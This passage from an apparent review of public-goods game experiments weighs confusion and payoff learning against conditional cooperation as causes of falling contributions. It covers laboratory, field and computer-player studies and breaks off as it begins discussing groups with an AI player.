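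The disappearance of the jump is good evidence against plain altruism, because an altruist can help people who don't see her doing it. It fits selfish players who contribute to get contributions back, like those in Ambrus and Pathak's model. But it would also fit conditional cooperators who hope to lead by example, since others can't respond to contributions they don't see.

The jump in contributions after a restart with computer players is hard to explain by either concern for others or simple learning. People who had learned that a contributed token returns only 0.4 should not start contributing again. They must have learned something narrower, perhaps that contributing is profitable early in a game and stops being profitable later. That belief is false when the computers don't respond to contributions, but ten rounds of earnings wouldn't necessarily correct it.

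A restart effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 borrower groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically five people, repaid a shared loan monthly, and all members lost access to further credit if the group failed to repay in full. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled payment they made fell by about 0.6 percentage points per month, then rose by 4.2 points when the next loan began.

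Sabin and colleagues argue that learning can't explain this, because groups were still at risk of collapse years after their first loan. In interviews, borrowers described members as "lethargic" and "tired of paying". The lender's staff reminded groups of their obligations before each new loan, so the jump could reflect the reminder as well as the fresh start. Repaying can also be in a borrower's own interest, unlike contributing in the standard game. The study doesn't establish whether laboratory participants are confused, but it shows that contributions can fall and rebound among people who know the rules well.

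### Playing with computers

Andreoni made an early attempt to measure confusion in 1995. In one version of his game, he paid participants by rank, with whoever contributed least paid the most. Contributing couldn't increase the group's total earnings, so he counted contributions in this version as confusion. By comparing it with two other versions, he concluded that kindness and confusion were about equally important, although his method left many contributions unclassified.

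Houser and Kurzban's 2002 paper, *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared play with people and play with computers more directly. Twenty Arizona undergraduates played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens each and a return of 0.5. Another 32 each played with three computers. Before every decision, they saw on screen the total the computers would contribute and a reminder that their own choice couldn't change it.

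| Tokens contributed | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| With computers | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |

When the other players are computers, a participant's contribution benefits neither herself nor anyone else, so Houser and Kurzban attribute such contributions to confusion. By this measure, confusion accounts for 54 per cent of the contributions in the ordinary game (28.6 divided by 52.8). They also conclude that falling confusion explains the whole decline, since contributions fell by 32 points with computers and by only 11 with people.

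The estimate for the level of contributions is more convincing than the one for the decline. If confusion were the same in both conditions, contributions from social motives would have grown from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last. It seems more likely that people learned faster with the computers. They knew the computers' contribution in advance, which made the cost of contributing their own tokens easier to see, and Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may have been clearer in that condition. If people did learn faster with the computers, confusion fell by less than 32 points among those who played with other people, and we can't tell how much of the 11-point fall in their contributions it explains. That fall also comes from just five groups and is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

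### Contribution tables filled in for computers

In 2010, Ferraro and Vossler had people fill in the contribution table for a group of computers, to test whether rising entries show a preference. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West did the same in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). According to Katuščák and Miklánek's summary, about half of the participants in both studies were conditional cooperators, the usual share in games with people. In the 2016 study, the conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game.

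These studies had only 40 and 72 participants, and no participant filled in both a table for playing with people and one for playing with computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment at the University of Lausanne in which 845 people filled in both tables for the standard game. The instructions said that each computer would contribute a random amount, and participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with computers only.

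| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Perfect matchers | 10% | 8% |
| Average entry (of 20 tokens) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The study classified people by their behaviour in both tables. A fair-minded person who understands the payoffs should match other people's contributions and give computers nothing, but only 7 per cent did this. Nine per cent gave nothing to either, and 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Even when the boxes were already filled in with zeros, 70 per cent of the 64 people who saw them changed at least some and paid to contribute to the computers.

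Counting only 7 per cent as genuine conditional cooperators is too strict, though. Someone who contributes 10 to people and 3 to computers in the same row distinguishes between them, but if her entries for the computers rise, the study classes her as confused. Katuščák and Miklánek's placebo tables also showed that the format prompts people to write rising numbers, so some of the similarity between the two tables comes from their shared 21-row format.

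The rising entries may also reflect habit or a norm. In daily life, people who match what others do usually get along well, and they may apply the rule without asking whom it benefits. The 2022 study accepts this possibility but argues that people would also misapply such a habit in one-time games with strangers, so the usual table wouldn't measure a social preference in either case.

That reply undermines the claim that the table measures altruism, but it doesn't rule out matching as an explanation of the decline. Someone who matches out of habit, or because she mistakenly thinks matching earns her more, still lowers her contribution when the others lower theirs, as long as she keeps responding in the same way. Tables filled in for computer partners can't test whether people keep doing so, because participants fill them in once and learn nothing from the result. To find out how much people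 learn from their earnings, experimenters had to repeat the game with the other players hidden.

### The black box

In a black-box game, participants don't know that they are in a group. In the design that Burton-Chellew and West (2022) describe in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, each participant has 20 virtual coins per round and decides how many to put into a "black box", which returns an uncertain number. The instructions say that the return depends on the participant's input and a chance component. In fact the participants are playing an ordinary public-goods game with one another, and the other players' contributions are the chance component.

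Since the players don't know about one another, they can't be generous, fair or disappointed with one another. They can only try an amount, see what they earn and adjust. In the original black-box experiment, published in 2013, inputs started at 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent by round 16. Contributions followed nearly the same path in a normal game where players could see one another's decisions.

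Learning this way is hard because, in the standard game, the others' contributions can change a participant's payoff by up to 24 tokens, while her own can change it by only 12. Suppose that she contributes 10 tokens while the others average 10, and she earns 26. If she contributes 12 in the next round and the others average 12, she earns 27.2, even though her two extra tokens cost her 1.2.

Burton-Chellew and West measure this difficulty by a player's "influence", the share of the possible range of her payoffs that her own decision controls. With *m* for the marginal per capita return (below 1) and *N* for the group size,

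influence = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*N* − 1)]

In the standard game, this influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. It is lower in larger groups and at higher returns, so people should learn more slowly there. Burton-Chellew and West tested this prediction by having 216 people in Oxford play three different black boxes. At most five of them suspected afterwards that the experiment had anything to do with other people. The later paper repeated the boxes with hidden computers in place of hidden people, so that nobody's learning could affect anybody else's, and then ran the two difficult boxes for 40 rounds.

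| Black box | Influence | Last input, hidden people, 16 rounds | Last input, hidden computers, 16 rounds | Last input, hidden computers, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, return 0.4 | 43% | 3.0 coins | 4.7 coins | not run |
| 3 players, return 0.8 | 11% | 10.1 coins | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 players, return 0.4 | 12% | 10.3 coins | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |

When influence was high, inputs to the box with hidden people fell from 46 to 15 per cent. When influence was low, participants had learned almost nothing after 16 rounds, but inputs were clearly lower after 40. People can therefore learn to contribute less just by seeing their own earnings, and at a plausible speed.

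Like Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, the black-box experiment shows that one mechanism is enough to produce a realistic decline. It doesn't show that this mechanism produces the decline in the ordinary game, where participants have read the payoff rules and know they are playing with people. In a joint analysis with Heinrich Nax and Peyton Young, Burton-Chellew and West found signs of learning from earnings in the ordinary game too. Players also responded somewhat to one another's contributions, but only when they couldn't see one another's earnings.

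### Rates of decline in 237 games

If learning drives the decline in ordinary games, contributions should fall faster in games that give players more influence. Consistent with this, Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions fell faster in smaller groups and at lower returns. Across the 47 combinations of group size and return in their 237 published games, influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and return did as separate variables.

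Burton-Chellew and West also compared models in which people respond to unfairness or become more patient when contributing does more good, but none predicted the rates as well as the learning models. Influence mattered less in games that showed players the earnings of their group members, probably because people could then see directly that low contributors earned more. Contributions also generally fell faster in these games. A player who fully understood the payoffs would learn nothing from seeing these earnings, since she could calculate them from the contributions.

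Ten further games offered a return above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. The 255 participants contributed 66 per cent of their tokens on average at first, and contributions rose slowly. A selfish or altruistic player who understood the game would not keep a third of her tokens, though a spiteful one might, since each token she keeps reduces what the others earn.

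The comparison with unselfish models assumes that the mix of conditional cooperators and free riders doesn't depend on the group size or the return, which is doubtful. In two-person games, Gächter and colleagues found that people reciprocate less when keeping the money pays more. If the same holds here, a lower return would make people less willing to match others' contributions, which would lower the steady level and make contributions fall faster, as the learning account predicts. However, Struwe and colleagues found no effect of the return in one-time games, so this explanation is also uncertain. The effect of group size is harder to explain by preferences, because Li and Noussair found the same share of conditional cooperators in groups of different sizes.

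### Separating earnings from the others' choices

Participants in most repeated games see both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated these two kinds of feedback in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. In Lausanne, 616 people played nine rounds of the standard game in 154 fixed groups, which differed only in the feedback they received after each round. The table shows the results. The rates for the groups that saw neither or both were calculated from the estimated differences.

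| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 points | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent in groups that saw only contributions. The decline was faster in the earnings-only groups by 1.7 percentage points per round (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

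Participants who know their earnings can work out what the others contributed, so the groups that saw only earnings could have been reacting to one another. But contributions also fell faster in the groups that saw both earnings and contributions than in those that saw only contributions, by 1.5 points per round. Someone who understands the payoffs and sees the contributions learns nothing new from her earnings. This comparison is the best evidence that part of the decline is learning, because neither disappointment nor imperfect matching predicts that redundant information will matter.

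The evidence that reactions to others don't matter is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups whose members saw each other's contributions than in groups that received no feedback. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster, partly because only 21 groups received no feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore go too far in calling the effect "negligible".

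Participants also played a round with computers that chose at random, once before the main game and once after it. In the first round, 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their money. In the second, the average was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the feedback, and it fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment in other people wouldn't make anyone less generous to computers, so the fall also suggests that participants had learned about the payoffs. People who had received no feedback also contributed less, possibly because they had time to reread the instructions.

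At the end of their experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should let her contribution depend on what the others contribute. Only 25 per cent correctly answered no. Fifty-three per cent said yes, 19 per cent said sometimes, and 3 per cent didn't know. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that these shares resemble the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators, and suggest that the types may be levels of understanding.

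Their own data don't fully support this. Among the 153 people who answered correctly, 69 per cent contributed to the computers before the game and 49 per cent did so afterwards. Among the others, the figures were 86 and 77 per cent, so understanding does matter. But since about half of those who answered correctly still gave money to a computer after the game, either the question is a poor test of understanding or something other than misunderstanding, such as habit, also makes people contribute.

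Participants also chose the description that best fit their motives. Fifty-four per cent said they wanted to make as much money as possible, and 6 per cent wanted to make more than the others. Twenty-eight per cent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent wanted the group to earn as much as possible. Greed isn't flattering, so the combined 60 per cent for the first two motives probably doesn't exaggerate how people saw themselves at that moment. But they answered after nine rounds in which contributions had mostly fallen, and may have been describing how they ended up playing. Even so, 40 per cent chose a social motive, far more than the 7 per cent that the tables for computers suggest.

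### Telling people the best strategy

If people contribute because they don't know that contributing nothing pays best, telling them should lower contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* with 93 undergraduates in Munich, who played in groups of three with 20 points each and a return of 0.5. About half read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing maximises a person's own income whatever the others do, that the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, and that people who contribute more than the rest of their group end up earning less. All participants filled in a contribution table and then played ten rounds in fixed groups.

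| | With the extra paragraph | Standard instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 48 |
| Control questions answered correctly | 81% | 75% |
| Conditional cooperators | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Free riders | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Average belief about the others | 8.3 | 10.7 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation. The informed participants contributed 7.5 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give only because nobody has told them it costs them money.

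However, the sample is too small to show that the information had no effect. Granulo and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only drops of about 3.4 points or more, which is over a third of the average contribution. Adjusting for beliefs and table entries lowers that threshold to 1.6 points, but the adjustment would hide any effect the paragraph has through people's expectations of others. The observed drop of 1.7 points would matter if it were real. The paragraph also didn't significantly improve answers to the control questions, so it may not have reduced confusion much.

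The experiment provides even less evidence about the decline. Informed participants have less to learn, so the confused-learner account predicts a slower fall among them. With beliefs and table entries held constant, contributions fell by 0.23 points per round under the standard instructions and by 0.07 points per round less with the extra paragraph. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.23 points either way, so the data are compatible with informed participants' contributions falling just as fast or hardly at all.

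### The dispute over comprehension tests

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to minimise confusion by training participants more thoroughly. In two experiments, participants contributed significantly more when they played with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role in games with people. They suggest that those who contribute to computers are mainly following social norms.

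Two critical letters appeared in the same journal that summer. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues used two comprehension questions. Wang and colleagues' own question asked how much a selfish player should contribute if the others contribute 30 units, and 4 per cent of participants in the second study got it wrong. The other, from the 2016 study with computers, asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, and 74 per cent got it wrong, although everyone had already passed a quiz on the payoffs.

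Wang and colleagues consider the 2016 question "not directly relevant" to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues answer that someone who understands the game should get both right. They suggest that the question identifies people who wrongly believe their choice can influence the others within the same round. They also note that Wang and colleagues, with only 72 participants, had little chance of detecting a link between wrong answers and behavioural types.

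Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues can't show that more training reduced confusion, because their study had no comparison group with the usual, briefer training. Fosgaard and Wengström also find it odd to dismiss confusion when participants contributed substantially while playing with computers. Their earlier work used six questions, with payment for correct answers, to test whether participants knew the best strategy for themselves and for the group. It found substantial confusion about both, and the amount changed when the experimenters described the same game as taking from a project instead of giving to one.

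Estimates of how many participants are confused depend heavily on the test.

| Study | Test | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Struwe and colleagues | Participants say whether they fully understood the task | 2.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, study 1 | Best contribution if the others contribute 30 | 2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, study 2 | Best contribution if the others contribute 30 | 4% |
| Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2,042 people) | Similar to Wang and colleagues' question | about 40% |
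| Wang and colleagues, study 2 | Whether the best contribution depends on the others | 74% |
| Burton-Chellew and Guérin | Whether the best contribution depends on the others | 75% |

The last two figures are nearly identical, although Wang and colleagues' participants had more training. Training may not remove this misunderstanding, or many people may misread the question. Wang and colleagues' question has the opposite weakness, because it covers only one situation. A participant can know that zero is best when the others contribute 30 and still believe that the answer changes when they contribute 5. Asking for the most profitable contribution at several levels of the others' contributions would distinguish such participants from those who know that zero is always best.

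In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argue that confusion "should be minimized rather than used to explain cooperation", and they likewise reject it as an explanation in their reply to Fosgaard and Wengström. Minimizing confusion is sensible in future experiments, but most of the declines that researchers want to explain come from experiments with ordinary instructions, in which any confusion was already present.

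### How much of the decline each account explains

The feedback experiment in Lausanne allows a rough division of the decline among its possible causes. Contributions fell by 3.4 points per round in groups that saw both their earnings and other members' contributions. They fell by 1.0 point, about 30 per cent as much, in groups that saw neither and so could not have been learning from earnings or reacting to disappointing contributions. How the remaining 70 per cent divides between those two causes depends on the order in which the two kinds of feedback are added.

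| Source of the decline | If others' contributions are added first | If own earnings are added first |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.0 points (29%) | 1.0 points (29%) |
| Seeing others' contributions | 0.9 points (26%) | about 0 |
| Seeing own earnings | 1.5 points (44%) | 2.6 points (76%) |

By these estimates, learning from earnings explains between two fifths and three quarters of the decline, and reactions to others explain at most about a quarter. The statistical uncertainty is large, especially for the reactions to others. The estimates also come from one laboratory, where students new to the game played nine rounds. Experienced players who contribute steadily and then stop just before the end, like those in Ambrus and Pathak's experiments, are probably not learning the payoffs.

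The two accounts also overlap. More than half of the Lausanne participants believed that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. A participant who believes this and gives a little less than the others is both confused and an imperfect matcher.

Some people do match others' contributions knowingly, since the strong matchers in Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment adjusted to new payoffs. For newcomers to the standard game, learning about the payoffs probably causes about half of the decline or somewhat more. Reactions to others probably cause a smaller part, some of which is due to misunderstanding.

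## Experiments that change the group, and evidence from the field

If contributions fall partly because people respond to one another, how a group's contributions change over time should depend on who is in it, even when every token pays the same. Some experimenters have tested this by putting cooperative people together. Others have let group members fine one another or added programmed players whose contribution never changes.

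### Groups of like-minded people

For *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) recruited 231 first-semester students at the University of St. Gallen. The students played in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.6. Some sessions included sorting.

1. Each participant made a single contribution in a one-time game, without knowing that it would affect anything later.
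2. The experimenters ranked everybody in the session by that contribution. The top three people formed one group, the next three another, and so on.
3. Participants learned how the experimenters had formed the groups and what their new partners had contributed in the one-time game.
4. Each group played ten rounds together.

In the comparison sessions, people played the ten rounds in randomly composed groups. Gächter and Thöni divided the groups of each kind into thirds, ranking the sorted groups by the one-time contributions and the random groups by their contributions over the ten rounds. This makes the comparison demanding for the top third, because the top random groups were selected for having contributed the most. The table gives averages in tokens, and the ten-round averages in the bottom row are calculated from the other figures.

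| Third of the groups | One-time contribution, sorted groups | Ten rounds, sorted groups | Ten rounds, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom | 0.8 | about 8 | about 4 to 5 |

Across all groups, sorting raised contributions from 9.5 to 13.9 tokens. In the top sorted groups, the median contribution was still 20 tokens in the last round.

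The middle groups are the best evidence that people respond to their partners. They started at about the same level as the middle third of the random groups and then raised their contributions. People who are learning from their earnings that contributing costs them money have no reason to contribute more. Gächter and Thöni suspect that many participants hold back at first for fear of free riders, and stop once they see that their group has none.

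Contrary to Gächter and Thöni's prediction, the bottom groups contributed about 8 tokens over ten rounds, if anything more than the least cooperative random groups. They stopped completely in the last round. Their members had contributed almost nothing in the one-time game, so they presumably understood it. They look like the selfish players in Ambrus and Pathak's model, who contribute while doing so can still bring in contributions from others.

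The experiment is less informative about the decline itself. Contributions in the random groups were also fairly stable until round 8, so there was little gradual decline for sorting to prevent. Imperfect matching would also predict a slower fall among cooperative people, whereas contributions in the top groups barely fell. Those groups probably contained many people who matched fully or gave a lot regardless, but a single contribution can't distinguish them from people who matched only partly and expected others to give a lot.

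Participants also knew they had been sorted, which may have raised their expectations as much as their partners' behaviour did. Gächter and Thöni suggest repeating the experiment without telling participants about the sorting. They cite two working papers, by Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues and by Burlando and Guala, in which sorting seems to have raised contributions even though participants didn't know about it. However, Ockenfels and Weimann sorted people by their behaviour over ten rounds of repeated play and found no effect.

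### Predicting a group's contributions from its members

Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, examined groups whose members knew nothing about one another's types. The 84 Arizona undergraduates played in groups of four, with 50 tokens each and a return of 0.5. After everyone had made a first contribution, members took turns seeing the group's current total, and each could then change her own contribution. The game stopped at random after 8 to 38 decisions, and only the contributions at that moment counted for payment. The computer then reshuffled the groups. Each session ran seven to ten games.

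For each participant, Houser and Kurzban fitted a straight line relating her contributions in the first seven games to the average contribution she had just seen.

| Type | Fitted line | Share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Below 25 tokens throughout | 20% | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | Rises from below 25 to above 25 | 63% | 1 |
| Cooperator | At or above 25 tokens throughout | 13% | 2 |
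| Unclassified | Falls from above 25 to below 25 | 4% | |

These definitions are looser than those for the contribution table. A "free rider" here may give up to 24 tokens. A group's score is the sum of its members' points and could range from 0 to 8. Each additional point was associated with about 21 more tokens in the project at the end of the game, out of a possible 200. The predicted final total was about 53 tokens for a group with a score of 2 and about 116 for a group with a score of 5.

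Part of that link is automatic, since the same decisions determine both the types and the final contributions. The additional games are a better test because Houser and Kurzban did not use them to classify people. In those games, one more point was associated with about 25 more tokens. Because people were grouped at random, the differences between groups can't come from cooperative people choosing to play together.

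The types were less fixed than the scores imply. In the first seven games, free riders added 0.23 tokens for each extra token the others contributed, but in the later games they added 0.87. Only the conditional cooperators behaved the same way throughout.

The design also bears on the dispute over learning. Average contributions fell from 60 per cent of the tokens to about 35 per cent within a game, although nobody earned anything until the game was over. The only new information participants received between decisions was the others' contributions, so they could have been reacting to those but not to disappointing earnings. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the late averages include only the longer games.

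### Why one free rider does so much damage

Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, showed participants each partner's contribution, not only the average. The 123 students at an Australian university played in groups of three with a return of 0.5. Each had 6 points and could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, which gave ten possible combinations of the two partners' contributions. Each participant filled in a row for every combination.

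By Cheung's criteria, 41 participants (33 per cent) were conditional cooperators and 61 (50 per cent) were free riders. The conditional cooperators contributed 0.83 points more for each extra point in their partners' average contribution, and 0.14 points less for each point of difference between the two partners' contributions. If one partner gave 2 and the other 6, a conditional cooperator would therefore give about half a point less than if both gave 4.

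A conditional cooperator raises her contribution by 0.55 points for each extra point from the less generous partner, but by only 0.28 points for each extra point from the more generous one. In a mixed group, a low contributor therefore lowers conditional cooperators' contributions about twice as much as a high contributor raises them. Under standard inequity aversion, conditional cooperators would ignore the more generous partner.

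This is a second source of imperfect matching, which the Zurich simulations left out because their tables contained only averages. It may also explain why sorting works, since members of a sorted group have smaller differences to react to. But the estimate comes from a small number of people, and among the 62 participants who contributed something in at least one row, Cheung found no detectable response to the difference.

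### Letting members punish one another

Whereas sorting changes whom people respond to, punishment can lower the earnings of those who contribute less than others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a draft of an article published in 2000, added a second stage to the standard game. After each round, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them up to ten punishment points each. Every point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points given to one person cost the punisher 1 token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

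All 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, though not all in the same order. Forty of them stayed in fixed groups. The other 72 were randomly regrouped each round, with a chance below 0.05 per cent of meeting the same three people again in the next round. The screen listed the other members in a new random order each round, so nobody could build an individual reputation or take revenge for an earlier round.

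Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens. In the fixed groups with punishment, 82.5 per cent of participants contributed all 20 tokens in the last round, when a selfish player has no later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating.

A small amount of punishment can make free riding unprofitable. Someone who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if she had joined them. If each of the three assigns her one point, she loses 30 per cent and ends with 30.8. But the punishment costs her 13.2 tokens and the others 3 between them, a total of 16.2, while her free riding cost the group only 12. Punishment therefore leaves the group richer only if it raises contributions in later rounds, or if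 the threat of it is enough to deter free riding.

The same trade-off applies to Gächter and Thöni's students, some of whom could pay 1 token to take away 3. In random groups, punishment raised average contributions from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens. At their return of 0.6, this increase is worth about 5.5 tokens per person per round. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens in all, so the gain disappears if members assign more than about 1.4 points each per round. The top sorted groups contributed as much without punishment as the best random groups did with it.

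The effect of punishment also depends on who is in the group. Groups made up of people who had contributed almost nothing in the one-time game punished the most, but this only kept their contributions stable, at an average of 8.8 tokens. With punishment, the least cooperative third of randomly formed groups averaged 14.1 tokens. Gächter and Thöni remark that free riders seem unimpressed by fines from other free riders.

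Much of punishment's effect on contributions comes from the threat of it. Cheung's participants played two one-time games, one with punishment and one without, and learned no results until they had finished both. Average contributions were higher with punishment whether that game came first (3.1 points compared with 1.4) or second (2.1 compared with 1.5), so people contributed more before anyone had fined them. Participants fined a group member more when that member contributed less and when the third member contributed more, which suggests that they judged a low contribution by what the rest of the group was doing.

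These results fit the imperfect-matching account, because fines for falling short should push the slope of people's response to others' contributions towards 1, where contributions can hold steady. But they don't count against the confused-learner account, because a selfish person who learns from her earnings would also contribute more if low contributions brought fines. The stronger evidence for reciprocity is that people gave up money to fine strangers, even though doing so earned them nothing.

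### Players who never change

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, examined whether a few steady contributors can keep everyone else contributing. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and arranged 24 of them at a time in a network. Each person had the same five neighbours for all ten rounds and 10 points per round. Every point that she or a neighbour contributed earned her 0.4 points.

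Some networks consisted of four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group connected to everyone else in it. Others linked people roughly at random, so most of a person's neighbours were not connected to one another. Suri and Watts expected conditional cooperators to reinforce one another in the tight groups and contribute more there. In 23 games among humans, the shape of the network made no detectable difference to contributions, which fell in every game.

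In the next 30 games, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions, contributing either 10 points or nothing in every round. Nearly every human had exactly one computer-controlled neighbour. Computer players that always contributed fully raised the contributions of the 20 humans, and those that always contributed nothing lowered them. Close-knit neighbourhoods therefore reinforced low contributions as readily as high ones.

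Because the experimenters decided what the programmed players did, this is direct evidence that people respond to others' contributions. In the separate groups of six, the five humans together contributed 1.04 extra points for each point the programmed player contributed above what humans contributed in the same position. If the five had matched perfectly, they would have drifted towards the programmed player's contribution and eventually added five points for each extra point. Assuming straight-line responses and contributions that had settled, the figure of 1.04 implies a slope of about 0.57, which is imperfect matching but somewhat closer than in the Zurich tables. The comparison rests on only three sets of groups with full contributors and four without, and ten rounds may have been too few for contributions to settle.

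Across the five networks, each extra point contributed by the programmed players raised the humans' contributions by between 0.80 and 1.38 points. Paying a few people to contribute steadily would therefore have increased other people's contributions by roughly as much as it cost.

Suri and Watts then ran 20 games to test how far the effect spreads. They put the four full contributors in two adjacent pairs, which left some humans with two programmed neighbours and others with none. The effect reached only direct neighbours. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in the games without programmed players.

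Imperfect matching predicts something close to this. If a programmed player gives 5 points more than a human would have, each neighbour contributes about 1 point more. The next person sees five people, including that neighbour, so the average she sees rises by 0.2 points and her contribution by about 0.1, far too little to detect in 20 games.

People with two programmed neighbours contributed more than people with none but less than people with one, although a rising contribution table implies that they should contribute the most. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free ride. Hump-shaped contribution tables show the same pattern, but only about one participant in eight fills in such a table. The two conditions also ran in different weeks. To check whether participants had become less generous in the meantime, Suri and Watts ran more games among humans only and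 found slightly higher contributions than before.

The same participants often came back, some for as many as 40 games, and the most experienced contributed neither more nor less on average than newcomers. If people contribute mainly because they haven't yet learned the payoffs, 40 games should have been enough to learn them. Suri and Watts found no sign that more cooperative people were more likely to return.

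### Donations and forests

Outside the laboratory, experimenters can rarely choose who belongs to a group, but they can choose what people learn about others. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, studied university students' donations to funds for other students. They told some randomly chosen students that a high share of their fellow students had donated, and gave others a lower figure. Those given the higher figure were somewhat more likely to donate.

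Students were randomly assigned the figure they saw, so the information caused the difference. Confusion can't easily explain it, because donors know they get nothing back from the fund. But each student could only donate a fixed sum or nothing, so the experiment can't show whether people give less than others do. It also doesn't follow a group over time. Houser and Kurzban cite this work and an experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley as field support for conditional cooperation.

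The 2026 study of borrower groups in Sierra Leone follows groups over time. But nobody measured the borrowers' types, so we can't tell from the data whether groups with more conditional cooperators kept cooperating longer.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a shared forest. A member who cuts more than her share benefits alone, while the whole group bears the loss. The researchers used an experiment to measure the proportion of conditional cooperators in each group and a survey to measure how much effort members put into monitoring the forest. The outcome was the condition of the forest. Groups with a higher proportion of conditional cooperators had better-kept forests, and monitoring was one way those members enforced cooperation.

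The finding matches laboratory results on two points. Groups with more conditional cooperators did better, as in Houser and Kurzban's games, and conditional cooperators also took on the burden of enforcement. But the finding doesn't address the shortfall in matching, and a comparison of forests at one point in time can't show a decline.

The field evidence also can't establish the direction of cause as the laboratory experiments can, because nobody assigned villagers to forest groups at random. A well-run forest may teach people that cooperation pays, and so make them more willing to reciprocate in an experiment. Or a third factor, such as good leadership or distance from a timber market, may favour both the forest and the willingness to cooperate. Neither explanation is possible in Houser and Kurzban's games, because the computer drew the groups.

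*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* addresses part of this problem by using statistical methods to adjust for non-random group formation and pre-existing differences. Forest outcomes were best in groups that had both formal rules on forest use and cooperative values. Such corrections are weaker than random assignment because they depend on the researcher having found the right differences. Still, the result resembles the one in St. Gallen, where the option to punish did little for groups of free riders.

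## Experiments with AI players, AI advice and AI delegates

In Suri and Watts's networks, people did not know that some of their neighbours were programs, so they could respond only to the contributions. People who deal with an AI delegate will often know what it is, and they may feel less obliged to reciprocate its contributions. Most of the experiments with human participants test for this reaction. In other recent experiments, language models play the game themselves, usually with one another. The results give some idea of how a delegate would behave if its principal gave it no particular rule.

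### Groups with one AI player

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one programmed player in each group. Every player had 100 tokens per round, the marginal per capita return was 0.375, and the groups stayed together for ten rounds. Some groups learned that the fourth player was an AI, and the others believed it was a person. The program contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average contribution from the previous round, and participants didn't know which. After each round they saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not each other's contributions.

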